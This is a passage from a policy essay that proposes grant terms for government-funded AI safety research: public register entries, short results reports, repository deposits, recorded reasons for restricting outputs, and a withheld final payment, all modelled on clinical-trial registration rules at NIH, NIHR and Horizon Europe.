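A funder could remove some of these difficulties by making registration a condition of its grants and paying for the writing. It has also judged each team's competence, so readers have some reason to take a grantee's failed experiment seriously. But it can't do much about two of Scher's other worries. Private work would stay out of the database, and the gaps left by removing dangerous projects might reveal what was removed.

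*Reproducibility* (2025) calls a preregistration mandate viable for AI research but relies on publishing venues and reviewers to impose it. A conference can refuse a paper whose authors did not register their experiment, but it cannot enforce the mandate on a team that never submits a paper. A funder would be better placed to do so.

Other proposals would register AI products. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposes that governments keep registries of the most advanced models, with details such as their size, training data and computing power. *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* (Hill) proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the medical register, where organisations would assess the psychological, ethical and social effects of new products before releasing them. Both proposals would cover companies that take no public money, but they would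 not reveal what happened in a research project that never led to a product.

### Terms that a funder could adopt

A government that wanted to learn from the older rules could put these five terms in its safety grants:

1. When the funder makes an award, it publishes a register entry that gives the research question, the planned experiments, the partners and the end date. Later changes stay visible.
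2. The team files a public results report of a few pages by a date fixed in the grant. The report accounts for every experiment in the register entry, including those that failed or never took place.
3. The team deposits its papers, code and evaluation logs in a repository that the funder names.
4. The team may delay or restrict an output for listed reasons. It records the reason and a date for reviewing the decision, and the register shows that the output exists.
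5. The funder keeps back 10 per cent of the grant until the team has filed its report.

The idea of a register comes from clinical trials, where registers let outsiders see which results are missing. NIHR has shown that a funder can do the same for other research. It opens a public page for each study when it signs the contract, then adds the protocol, any amendments and the results. Wright and colleagues explain that NIHR keeps the cost low by using its existing grant-management database. DSIT likewise already holds each team's application and milestones, so it would mainly need to remove confidential details.

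A mathematician can't list experiments in advance, so a theory project would register its questions instead. Entries should also be short, because researchers in a survey cited by *Reproducibility* recommended preregistration overall but found that it could add stress and lengthen projects. Each entry needs a number that the team must quote in everything it releases. France's automatic monitor found the papers for only 10 of the 36 Rennes trials that had published their main results, and many of the papers it missed did not give the trial's registration number.

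The results report combines NIH's rule for trials with NSF's public summaries. NIH allows a year, while *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) found a median of 22 months between the end of an NIHR study and publication. Many AI models would be out of date by then, so a short report without peer review suits the field better. It should be due before the grant ends, while the team still has staff to write it. That would also let DSIT pay for the work, since its grants cover only costs from the funding period.

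The extra effort should be small. Grantees already write a final report for AISI, and most could publish the same text with any sensitive passages in a separate annex. Staff at Rennes estimated that posting a trial's results would take a day on ClinicalTrials.gov and about five days on the European register. For projects that test models for dangerous abilities, the funder could take the report's headings from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society helped develop. The standard covers what an evaluation tests, how researchers ran it and how the results inform decisions.

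Like NIH's policy, the deposit rule names one repository, but it needs NSF's wider scope because NIH's policy would not cover most conference papers. To save authors unnecessary work, the funder could accept a link to an arXiv preprint that includes the changes made after peer review. AISI's own Systemic AI Safety Grants provide a precedent for requiring code release.

The rule on exceptions takes the practice of recording reasons from Horizon Europe and the use of controlled-access repositories from NIH. The accepted reasons should include the risk of misuse, which Horizon Europe does not name, along with personal data, unfixed security flaws and the confidential inputs that partners listed at the start. Embarrassment to a company or a government department should not count. Partners also need a deadline for settling disputes, which Horizon Europe lacks. Thirty days to object and a delay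 of no more than six months would be reasonable starting points, though no evidence from the older rules supports those exact numbers.

In the United States, Directive 189 would usually leave the decision to the team. The agency could only ask for a delay and require a record of the team's answer. Elsewhere, the funder could have a vote. If even a project's title would help an attacker, the funder could keep the whole entry private and publish only the number of such entries. Outsiders would then know how many entries were private, and Scher's worry about revealing gaps would be less serious.

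The held payment comes from NIH, with one change suggested by the French trials, which is that the team should get its money when it files the report, without waiting for a journal. Ten per cent would be £45,000 on an average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000, and £5,000 on the smallest, which AISI puts at £50,000. A small non-profit might struggle to pay its staff without even £5,000, so the funder should promise a quick decision. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, so it could get a similar effect without a new penalty by holding the last payment, which would be about 8 per cent of a one-year grant.

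Before releasing the money, an official would check only that the report covered every registered experiment. If payment depended on how good the results were, teams would have a reason to exaggerate them, and the funder would be paying for the selective reporting it was trying to prevent.
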